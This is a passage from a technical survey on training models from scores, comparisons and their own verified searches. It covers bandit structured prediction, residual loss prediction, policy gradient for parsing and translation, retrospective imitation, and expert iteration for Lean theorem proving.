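| Pretrained policy, unchanged | None | 47.2 | 44.2 | 74.7 |
| Chang and colleagues' algorithm | Score | 2.3 | 18.6 | 31.8 |
| Policy gradient | Score and marked errors | 75.1 | – | 90.1 |
| BLS | Score and marked errors | 89.6 | 57.2 | 90.9 |
| DAgger | Correct outputs | 96.5 | 90.6 | 95.3 |

Training with the score alone made the policy far worse on all three tasks. Labeling every word a singular noun would have tagged about 14% of them correctly. High variance was one cause. Another was that the score covers the whole sentence, so a correct tag can still receive a cost of 450 if ten other words are wrong.

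In Sharaf and Daumé III's algorithm, BLS, the user crosses out the wrong parts of each output. BLS learns from these marks to predict whether an action is wrong in a given state. For each untried action, it then simulates the rest of the output and adds up the predicted errors, which gives the action a realistic cost instead of 0. Policy gradient, the basic form of reinforcement learning, makes a sampled output more or less likely according to its score. It did worse on tagging with the same marks, which suggests that the estimates for untried actions helped BLS, beyond the extra feedback.

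The best exploration rate for BLS was surprisingly high, at about 0.6, but BLS randomizes only one decision in each explored sentence. Sentences had around 30 decisions, so even $\epsilon = 1$ would make just 3.3% of decisions random. Sharaf and Daumé III also tried a version that always took the correct action when exploring. It did no better on tagging, at 89.2%, perhaps because the learner also needs data on the losses that bad actions lead to.

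### Dividing the loss among the decisions

Many users will give a score but won't mark individual errors. *Residual Loss Prediction* (Daumé III, Langford and colleagues, 2018) presents RESLOPE, an algorithm that learns to divide the score among the decisions. As it builds the output, it predicts how much each decision will add to the final loss. To judge one decision, it subtracts the predicted contributions of all the others from the actual final loss and treats the remainder as that decision's contribution.

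In their example, a tagger labels "International Conference for Learning Representations" and learns only that its loss is 2.

| | International | Conference | for | Learning | Representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag chosen | adjective wrongly tagged as noun | noun | preposition | noun wrongly tagged as verb | noun |
| Predicted cost | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Remainder | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

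For "Learning", the other predictions add up to 1.0, so the remainder is 1.0, which happens to be the true cost. But the predictions total 1.9 and the loss was 2.0, so every remainder is 0.1 above its prediction, including those for correct words. One output therefore isn't enough to tell which words were wrong. The costs can be told apart only over many outputs, in which correct and incorrect decisions occur in different combinations.

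The predictions also reduce the variance of the estimates. In the form known as doubly robust estimation, the cost of action $i$ is

$$\hat c(i) + \mathbf{1}[i = a]\,\frac{c - \hat c(i)}{p}$$

where $\hat c(i)$ is the predicted cost, $a$ is the action tried, $p$ is the probability of trying it, $c$ is its observed cost, and $\mathbf{1}[i=a]$ is 1 for the action tried and 0 for the others. In the example with three page sizes, suppose the prediction for "large" is 0.3. The estimate is then 0.6 when the algorithm tries it and 0.3 otherwise. The average is still 0.4, but the variance falls from 0.32 to 0.02. Even a rough prediction helps a good deal.

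*Residual Loss Prediction* compares RESLOPE with policy gradient and two more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and PPO. All four learned from scores alone, starting from pretrained policies. RESLOPE had the lowest loss of the four on all three language tasks, reducing the training error by over 25% on English tagging, about half on English parsing and about 10% on Chinese tagging. DAgger, which had the correct outputs, still did much better. RESLOPE also learned faster on three of four small games and control tasks, but did significantly worse than policy gradient and PPO at balancing a pole on a cart. The experimenters chose each algorithm's settings by its final results, which makes all of them look better than they are.

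RESLOPE's results depended heavily on a few design choices. When it used estimates like Chang and colleagues' instead of the formula above, the average loss on English tagging rose from 7.3 to about 21 wrong tags per sentence, in sentences of about 24 words. To explore, the standard version trains several policies, each on its own random sample of the examples, and lets them vote on which action to try. Using a single policy that chose at random, favouring actions with low predicted costs, raised the loss by about the same amount. Training on every decision in an output, rather than only one, was also important. The theory for this version is weaker, guaranteeing only that no one-step deviation would improve the policy.

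Dividing the final loss among individual decisions works best when it is the sum of the losses from those decisions. On artificial sequences of six numbers with such a loss, RESLOPE learned the true loss from each decision after about 20,000 sequences. When the final loss was not a sum, it took about 40,000 and performed worse. A pass-or-fail test for a program is even further from a sum, since one wrong token can cause the whole loss and a second may add nothing.

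### Scoring a whole translation

Another approach treats the complete output as a single action. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, use a model that gives each translation $y$ of a sentence $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{w\cdot\phi(x,y)}$. Here $\phi$ is a list of the translation's features, such as its length, and $w$ is a list of their weights. The model samples one translation $\tilde y$, receives its loss $\Delta(\tilde y)$, and updates the weights:

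$$w \leftarrow w - \gamma\,\Delta(\tilde y)\,\big(\phi(x,\tilde y) - \mathbb{E}[\phi(x,y)]\big)$$

The expectation is over the model's current probabilities, and $\gamma$ is the step size. Suppose the sampled translation has 12 words, the expected length is 10, the loss is 0.4 and $\gamma$ is 0.1. The weight for length then falls by $0.1 \times 0.4 \times 2 = 0.08$, which makes long translations slightly less likely. The change is proportional to the loss, so a loss of 0 leaves the weights unchanged. Each update is noisy, but the average update follows the gradient of the expected loss, so this is a form of policy gradient.

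Sokolov and colleagues adapted a French–English system trained on European Parliament debates to news commentary. The system chose each translation from a list of 5,000 candidates, and the loss was 1 minus the sentence's BLEU score. Learning from these scores alone raised the system's BLEU score from 25.8 to 27.1. Tuning on correct translations instead raised it to 28.5, so scores alone gave almost half that improvement. But tuning took only 1,057 correct translations, while learning from scores took up to 100 passes over 43,194 sentences, which could mean 4.3 million ratings from real users.

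Comparisons may be more useful than ratings. In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016), the system shows two translations and is told only which is better. It reached its best result after 115,000 comparisons, while learning from single scores took 370,000 rounds, and its final BLEU score was higher, at 27.3 instead of 26.7. The updates varied much less, probably because both translations are of the same sentence, so the sentence's difficulty largely cancels out. People also tend to find it easier to compare two translations than to grade one.

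Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, applied the same idea to neural translation. They adapted a system to a new domain using simulated scores and gained up to 5.89 BLEU points. They also used predictions of the score to reduce variance.

### What a missing or late answer costs

Treating each complete output as a single action makes the number of actions, $K$, enormous. For example, ten items can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. In *Bandit and Delayed Feedback in Online Structured Prediction*, Shibukawa, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) prove bounds for linear models that learn from scores for complete outputs, or from feedback that arrives late. The bounds limit how much a model's total loss exceeds the training loss of the best fixed model.

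$N$ is the number of rounds, $M$ the number of possible outputs and $D$ the delay in rounds. The last column gives each formula's value for ranking ten items over a million rounds, with a delay of 100 rounds where there is a delay. These values leave out constants, so only rough comparisons are meaningful.

| Feedback | Order of the bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking, at once | Constant | – |
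| Correct ranking, late | $D^{2/3}N^{1/3}$ | 2,200 |
| Score, at once | $N^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Score, late | $D^{1/3}N^{2/3}$ | 46,000 |
| Score, at once, with every ranking treated as unrelated | $\sqrt{MN}$ | 1,900,000 |

The last bound is useless here because the loss is at most 1 per round, so the total can't exceed a million anyway. The $N^{2/3}$ bound avoids the dependence on $M$ because rankings share parts. If the loss counts misplaced items, the score of one ranking also gives information about others that put some of the same items in the same places. Averaged over rounds, this bound shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$, like Chang and colleagues' guarantee, though the benchmarks differ.

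According to these formulas, a correct answer that arrives 100 rounds late is more useful than an immediate score. This holds for delays up to about $\sqrt N$ rounds, which is 1,000 in the example. So it may be worth waiting for an editor's corrections instead of relying on instant ratings. But the evidence is only theoretical, since the formulas are upper bounds and the experiments cover only the choice of a single label.

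### Policy gradient in place of a parsing oracle

When a parser uses a new set of actions, its developer often has correct trees but no dynamic oracle. The score of the finished tree can replace the oracle. Fried and Klein tested this on constituency parsers, which divide a sentence into nested phrases. For each training sentence, the parser samples several trees. Policy gradient then makes trees with an above-average F-score more likely and the others less likely.

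The cells below give F-scores for English, French and Chinese, in that order. The oracle column shows the best result from up to three ways of training with the oracle, so the comparison slightly favours the oracle.

| Parser | Recorded trees only | Policy gradient | Dynamic oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span-based | 91.0 / 81.5 / 83.3 | 91.4 / 81.4 / 83.5 | 91.5 / 81.7 / 84.0 |
| Top-down | 91.2 / 80.7 / 83.9 | 91.4 / 81.4 / 84.7 | 91.4 / 81.9 / 85.3 |
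| RNNG, small | 91.4 / 83.2 / 84.5 | 91.6 / 83.3 / 84.7 | 92.1 / 83.5 / 85.5 |
| RNNG, large | 91.7 / 83.1 / 84.5 | 92.3 / 83.2 / 85.6 | 92.6 / 82.9 / 86.0 |
| In-order | 91.6 / 82.7 / 85.5 | 92.2 / 83.3 / 87.0 | – |

Policy gradient beat training on recorded trees in 14 of 15 cases. Where an oracle existed, policy gradient gained 0.4 points on average, compared with 0.7 for the best oracle method. It was most useful for the in-order parser, which had no oracle. It usually needed more passes through the data than the oracle methods, and its results depended more on the number of sampled trees.

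Fried and Klein always included the correct tree among the samples, so these parsers learned from more than scores. They note that this amounts to combining policy gradient with ordinary training on recorded trees. In early trials it worked better than ordinary training followed by policy gradient on sampled trees alone. The experiment therefore supports policy gradient as a substitute for an oracle when correct trees exist, but it provides little evidence about learning without them.

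### Why training starts from a pretrained policy

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, write that all the reward-based methods they tested would fail if training started from scratch. A random policy would never produce a translation with a reward above zero, so it would have nothing to reinforce.

How much this matters depends on the loss. A random tagger with 45 tags gets about one tag in 45 right, so some of its outputs score better than others, and a learner can use those differences. If only a perfect sentence counted, a random tagger would succeed on a 20-word sentence about once in $10^{33}$ attempts. Partial credit probably explains the main exception among these experiments. In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, a system for marking noun phrases started with all its weights at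 zero and reached an F-score of 0.923, close to the 0.935 from training on correct outputs, though it needed 7.5 million scored outputs.

A score that gives partial credit does not guarantee success. Chang and colleagues proved that a learner starting from a poor policy can need exponentially many updates to reach even a local optimum. Starting from a pretrained policy avoids much of this difficulty, and when people give the scores, it also spares them a long period of scoring useless outputs.

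However, *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out that pretrained models concentrate their probability on a few tokens. Reinforcement learning samples from these probabilities, so it rarely tries other tokens. For example, a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in 2,000 samples from the same state. The paper found that giving every translation the same reward improved BLEU about as much as using real rewards, which suggests that training mostly reinforced what the model already preferred.

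Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated that test while adapting a German–English system to a new domain and got a different result. All the methods in the table used the same new data, but only the last one had access to the correct translations.

| Training on the new domain | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.4 |
| Policy gradient, same reward for every translation | 20.4 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU as reward | 22.6 |
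| The same, with the average reward subtracted | 24.5 |
| Minimum risk training, five translations per sentence | 27.1 |
| Supervised training on correct translations | 29.4 |

Giving every translation the same reward produced no improvement, so the content of the reward mattered. Subtracting the average reward helped because training then makes a below-average translation less likely instead of slightly more likely. Minimum risk training also compares several translations of the same sentence, and it improved the system about three quarters as much as supervised training did. But when the system trained on scores for data it had already learned from, the best method gained only about half a point. This may explain why equal rewards had looked as good as real ones in the earlier work.

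More exploration sometimes lowered the score. For plain policy gradient, making the system's choices more varied reduced it from 22.6 to 21.6, and making them less varied raised it to 23.8. The system was unfamiliar with the new domain, so more of its unusual choices were probably bad translations.

### Outcome rewards for language models

Developers of language models often reward only the outcome, such as a correct final answer or code that passes its tests. Software checks the outcome, so the model can attempt each problem many times, which real users would not tolerate. GRPO compares these attempts with one another, much as minimum risk training does with translations.

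If all the attempts at a problem get the same score, there is nothing to compare. When the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $G$ attempts include both a success and a failure is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 83%. That chance falls to 7.7% at a success rate of 1% and to 0.8% at 0.1%, so a weak starting policy wastes most of its attempts.

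Imitation can give such a model a much faster start. In Li and colleagues' comparison of coding agents, the students solved about 10% of the tasks at first, and imitating a teacher helped them far more than reinforcement learning did, though imitation also used more training tasks. A student with an average success rate of 10% may also never solve many of the tasks.

Outcome rewards do better than imitation when the model already succeeds fairly often or the demonstrations are unsuitable. In the *Self-Distilled Reasoner* experiments, for example, GRPO slightly improved models that got worse when they imitated terse solutions. In *Residual Advantage*, rewards contributed more than the teacher's guidance.

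These results come from small models, and no experiment varies the starting success rate while keeping everything else the same. Still, they suggest measuring that rate for each problem before training. Where it is close to zero, demonstrations or easier problems are likely a better use of computation than more attempts. If the checker can also return an error message, the message is worth using, as in SDPO.

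## Learning from the learner's own successful searches

A learner can search for a solution to a problem, even if it takes many wrong turns. If a program can confirm the solution, the learner can train on it as if an expert had supplied it. The search can replace the expert because it can find solutions that the learner cannot yet produce directly. Policy gradient also learns from a score like the program's check, but here the check only selects the examples, and the training is ordinary imitation. Unlike the searches that approximate a parsing oracle, or the beam-search training of Negrinho and colleagues, this search doesn't need to be given the correct output.

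### Removing the detours

*Learning to Search via Retrospective Imitation* (Song, Lanka and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to problems solved by searching a tree of partial solutions. The learner first imitates an expert on small problems, then searches new problems alone until it finds a solution. A program traces the path from the solution back to the root and treats everything off that path as a detour. The path without detours supplies new labels, and the learner trains again on these and the earlier data, as in DAgger.

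Suppose the learner explores this tree in numerical order:

```
1
├── 2
│   ├── 3  dead end
│   └── 4  dead end
└── 5
    ├── 6  dead end
    └── 7  solution
```

Tracing back from node 7 gives the path 1, 5, 7. At each point where the learner had a choice, the label is the available node on this path:

| Explored so far | Available next | Learner's choice | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5 | 2 | 5 |
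| 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7 | 6 | 7 |

The first and last rows teach the learner to avoid a detour, and the middle two teach it to leave one. DAgger would have needed an expert to provide these labels. But the labels are only as good as the search, since a better solution may lie in a part of the tree that the learner never explored.

A wrong choice here costs time but doesn't ruin the output, because the learner can go back. In a simplified model, each right decision brings the learner one step closer to the solution and each wrong one takes it one step further away. If the shortest path has $N$ steps and the learner errs at a rate of $\epsilon < 1/2$, the expected number of steps is

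$$\frac{N}{1-2\epsilon}$$

For a path of 20 steps, the learner needs 25 steps on average with 10% errors, 50 with 30% and 200 with 45%.

This approach is attractive mainly because the learner can move on to problems too large for the expert. Once it does well at one size, it starts on slightly larger problems, using data from its own searches. Song and colleagues tested this on three kinds of problem and provided demonstrations only at the smallest size.

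| Problem | Smallest size | Largest size | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through a maze | 11 × 11 squares | 31 × 31 squares | Squares explored |
| Planning a path past obstacles with at most a 2% risk of failure | 10 waypoints | 14 waypoints | Extra cost over the best path |
| Finding the fewest nodes that touch every link of a network | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | Size of the set found |

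Retrospective imitation beat the first baseline, a learner trained on the small demonstrations and then applied unchanged to larger problems, on all three tasks. In path planning, the DAgger version of this baseline found no valid path for about 60% of the larger problems. On mazes, retrospective imitation also beat DAgger trained on demonstrations at the full size. In one 31 × 31 maze, it explored 252 squares, compared with 271 for that version of DAgger and 333 for the hand-written rule that supplied the demonstrations.

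The commercial solver Gurobi also did worse than the learned search when limited to the same number of nodes. Its extra cost was about 50% higher with 14 waypoints, and it trailed by about 40% on the largest networks. These comparisons use node counts because the programs' running times were hard to compare, so they don't show that the learned search would finish sooner.

On a fourth task, combinatorial auctions, retrospective imitation did not improve on SCIP, another solver. Both solvers came close to their final results at the root of the tree, before the order of the search could matter. Anyone considering the method should therefore first check how much a solver's answer improves after the root.

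### Training a parser from answers alone

A semantic parser turns a question into a database query. Berant and Liang (2015), in *Imitation Learning of Agenda-based Semantic Parsers*, trained one on questions and their answers, without any correct queries. For "what city was abraham lincoln born in", their grammar allows over a million queries. The parser builds a query from smaller pieces, and each action is a choice of which piece to add next.

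For each training question, the procedure is as follows:

1. The parser samples actions from its current policy until it has up to 200 complete queries.
2. A program runs the queries and picks the one whose answer best matches the recorded answer. This query becomes the reference.
3. The parser starts again, with a strong preference for pieces of the reference.
4. Training keeps only the actions that built part of the reference and makes them more likely. The better the answer matched, the larger the change.

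The usual parser of the time built all the short pieces first, then longer ones, whether or not they looked useful. The table compares the two on the test questions. Accuracy is the average F-score of the answers, since an answer can be a list.

| | Fixed order | Learned order |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.6 | 49.7 |
| Actions per question | 18,127 | 1,346 |
| Time per question | 1,782 ms | 291 ms |

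Imitation made the parser six times as fast, but its accuracy on the development questions was slightly lower than with the fixed order, at 48.0 compared with 49.1.

The reference was essential. Development accuracy fell from 48.0 to 43.3 without step 4's selection of actions, and to 36.8 without step 3's preference. Removing both turns the method into policy gradient, which reached an accuracy of 1.2 because most sampled queries earned no reward.

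### Expert iteration

In the two methods so far, the learner's policy runs the search. Expert iteration adds a separate, slower search that the learner guides, so the expert improves along with the learner. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced it with Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Each round has four steps:

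1. The learner plays games against itself, which provides a set of positions.
2. In each position, a search guided by the learner looks for a good move.
3. The learner trains to imitate the search.
4. The improved learner becomes the search's new guide.

If the learner trains on the data from all rounds, leaving out step 4 turns the method into DAgger.

The search in these experiments simulated 10,000 games before each move and concentrated on the moves that did well. The learner, a neural network, trained on the share of simulations that each move received. If two moves received 52% and 48%, the network could learn that they were about equally good, which it could not learn from the final choice alone. Training on these shares made the network about 50 Elo points stronger than copying only the chosen move did, enough to win roughly 57% of games against it, although it predicted the chosen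 move no more accurately.

To guide the search, the network's probability $\hat\pi(a|s)$ for a move adds a bonus to that move's score:

$$100\,\frac{\hat\pi(a|s)}{n(s,a)+1}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have already tried the move. A move with a probability of 0.3 starts with a bonus of 30, which shrinks to 0.3 after 99 simulations. The search therefore starts with the moves to which the network gives high probability, but the simulation results soon outweigh those probabilities.

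After imitation alone, the network played about as well as the unguided search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. The search guided by the network won 97% of games against the unguided version. Guidance halved the search's speed, but giving the unguided search twice as many simulations would have won only 56%. After further rounds, the guided search won 59% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, even when MoHex used ten times as many iterations per move. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind developed independently, applied the same method to Go.

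### Expert iteration in proof search

Mathematical proofs suit the method because software can check them. In the proof language Lean, a state lists the known facts and the goals still to prove, and an action is a command, called a tactic, that performs one step of reasoning. Lean rejects invalid steps and confirms when a proof is complete.

*Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes BFS-Prover-V2, a language model that proposes tactics. Its search always extends the partial proof that scores best under the model's probabilities. Each round runs about ten million searches on roughly three million statements, and the model then trains on the steps of the successful proofs. The table gives results on miniF2F, a set of competition problems.

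| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| BFS-Prover, 7 billion parameters | 73.0% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 7 billion | 82.4% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 86.1% |
| The same, with a planner | 95.1% |

The second version had over three times as many statements to practise on and new ways of selecting data, so the 9.4-point gain has several possible causes. The planner is a general-purpose model that breaks a theorem into smaller goals at test time, so the result in the last row cannot be attributed to expert iteration. Another system, Seed-Prover, had already reached 99.6% on this test. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 41.4%.

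Instead of training the model, one could use the same computation to run longer searches with the original model. *Prover Agent* (2025) cites earlier work which found that alternating search with training proved more theorems than search alone for the same total computation.

The same approach can teach a model to repair mistakes. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), a prover repeatedly revises its last failed proof until Lean accepts a revision or the budget runs out. Successful revisions and proofs that worked the first time become training data. As the prover improves, its failed attempts change, so each round teaches it to repair the mistakes it currently makes.

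### When the search finds nothing

On hard problems, almost all the computation can go into failures that teach the learner nothing. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used more than 20,000 CPU days on expert iteration for another Lean prover, InternLM2.5-StepProver. Dong and Ma (2025) report in *STP* that 98.5% of the computation for generating proofs in that project yielded no proof, and that the prover solved only 13.2% of LeanWorkbook, its main training collection. In one of their own experiments, they generated 2.5 million attempted proofs of statements that their model had not yet proved, and only 131 were correct, about one in 19,000.

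The warning sign is a low number of newly solved problems per round. The overall success rate can hide this, because the learner keeps solving the same easy problems.

Some of the remaining problems may have no solution, so it is worth checking them before running longer searches. Dong and Ma examined 20 unproved statements from LeanWorkbook by hand and found that 13 were impossible to prove, for example because an assumption was missing. They estimate that even a perfect prover could solve only 39% to 69% of LeanWorkbook.

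To make up for the lack of successes, they have the model write its own exercises. Given a statement it has already proved, the model proposes a related one, called a conjecture. For example, from the fact that $1+x^2 \leq (1+x)^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, it proposed that $1+x^n \leq (1+x)^{2n}$ for every whole number $n \geq 1$. The prover then makes 32 attempts at each conjecture. If between one and eight succeed, the conjecture is hard but provable, and it can be used to train the model to propose similar ones. A filter drops conjectures whose proofs are unusually short relative to their statements, because these tend to be complicated only on the surface.

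In one run of this method, the prover solved at least 47% of its conjectures, which gave it far more successes to learn from. In a separate run, it solved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, more than twice the 13.2% that expert iteration solved. The 28.5% and 13.2% results came from different starting models, but the method also beat expert iteration when both started from the same model and generated the same number of proofs. Training on the conjectures as well as the LeanWorkbook proofs raised results on separate tests by 2 to 3 points, so the benefit extended beyond the training problems.

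*LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that conjectures generated as exercises tend to cluster around a few topics even when the starting statements are varied, and that the constantly changing data can make training unstable. Dong and Ma try to limit these problems by giving more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements, and by training a fresh model on the collected proofs at the end. When problems come in different sizes, a simpler way to keep them solvable for the learner is to increase the size gradually, as in retrospective imitation.

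### Right answers reached by wrong steps

A check of the final answer can also accept a bad solution. Suppose the question is "Which country hosted the 1936 Summer Olympics?" and the recorded answer is Germany. A query for the country that won the most medals that year also returns Germany. Berant and Liang's procedure compares only answers, so it could choose this query as the reference and train the parser to associate "hosted" with medals.

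If such coincidences vary from question to question, they tend to cancel out, as a careless annotator's mistakes do. For example, the medal query gives the wrong host for 2012, because it returns the United States and the host was the United Kingdom. But if the same wrong query returns the right answer for many of the training questions, the parser learns it as a rule.

Answer accuracy cannot show whether a solution reached the right answer by the wrong steps. One sign of this is that the solution stops working when someone changes a detail of the input, such as the year. Another is that, in a sample checked by hand, the answers are right far more often than the steps. When several solutions reach the recorded answer, running them all on changed inputs is an easy way to find those that disagree.

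The surest remedy is to check the steps as well as the answer. Lean does this automatically, so a completed proof contains no invalid step. But Lean can't check whether a formal statement correctly translates the original problem. In Dong and Ma's sample, four of the 20 statements were mistranslated, and a proof of one of these would count as a success.

A second model can check proofs written in ordinary language. According to a summary of its paper, DeepSeekMath-V2 trains a verifier to grade proofs against a rubric and rewards the prover for the quality of its proof rather than for its final answer. The verifier also makes mistakes, so it needs further training on proofs that are hard to grade.

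Steps can also be valid but pointless. Tracing a path back to the root removes some of them, and Berant and Liang's selection of actions does the same for queries. In BFS-Prover-V2, many of the tactics to which the model assigned the lowest probability were needlessly complicated, such as a powerful command with many unnecessary arguments used on a simple goal. Training therefore leaves out the least probable tactics, even when they belong to a correct proof. This could also discard an occasional brilliant step, although Xin and colleagues report that they seldom found such steps among these tactics.

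### Narrowing towards familiar solutions

A learner that trains on its own successes sees mostly the kinds of solution it already finds. It then finds these more reliably but becomes less likely to try other approaches. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) measured this in theorem proving and found that GRPO rarely reinforced correct proofs to which the model gave a low probability.

Comparing the success rate with one attempt per problem to the rate with many attempts can reveal narrowing. If the first rises while the second stays level, the learner is probably getting better at what it could already do. One round of training may not be enough to tell. In *FormalML* (2025), one round of expert iteration on 88,174 problems helped most when the prover had only one attempt, which could be an early sign of narrowing or just mean that the prover became more reliable. Less varied solutions and a long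 plateau are also signs of narrowing.

One precaution is to stop training on problems the learner finds easy. In *BFS-Prover*, Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025) first ran a search that considered only the model's most probable tactics. They removed every problem this search solved and did not train on those proofs. Over the rounds, the average proof length in two samples rose from 10.2 to 16.7 tactics, and the model kept using both short and long tactics.

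BFS-Prover-V2 applies a similar filter to individual steps, leaving out the tactics the model is already most confident about. This did not prevent plateaus, so Xin and colleagues added an occasional reset. In each reset, the current prover solves all the earlier problems again, often with shorter proofs. A strict filter keeps only the most useful steps, and these replace the old training data. A fresh copy of the original pretrained model then trains on them.

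The new model does worse than the old one at first but searches more widely. After each reset in their experiments, performance soon recovered and then passed its previous peak. They ran only one sequence of training rounds, without a parallel run that skipped the resets, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Dong and Ma also retrain from the original model at intervals, mainly to stop the prover from forgetting older techniques.

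*Rewarding the Unlikely* changes the reward instead. It ranks the $G$ attempts at a problem by their probability under the current model, with rank 0 for the most probable, and gives each correct attempt a reward of

$$1 - 0.25\,\frac{G-\text{rank}}{G}$$

A correct proof earns 0.75 if it is the most probable of eight attempts and about 0.97 if it is the least probable. Wrong proofs earn nothing, however improbable they are.

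In retrospective imitation, narrowing means returning to the first solution found. Song and colleagues recommend letting the learner take some random actions and keep searching until it has found several solutions, then training on the best. They found this most useful when moving to larger problems, where what the learner learned on smaller problems may no longer lead to the best solution.
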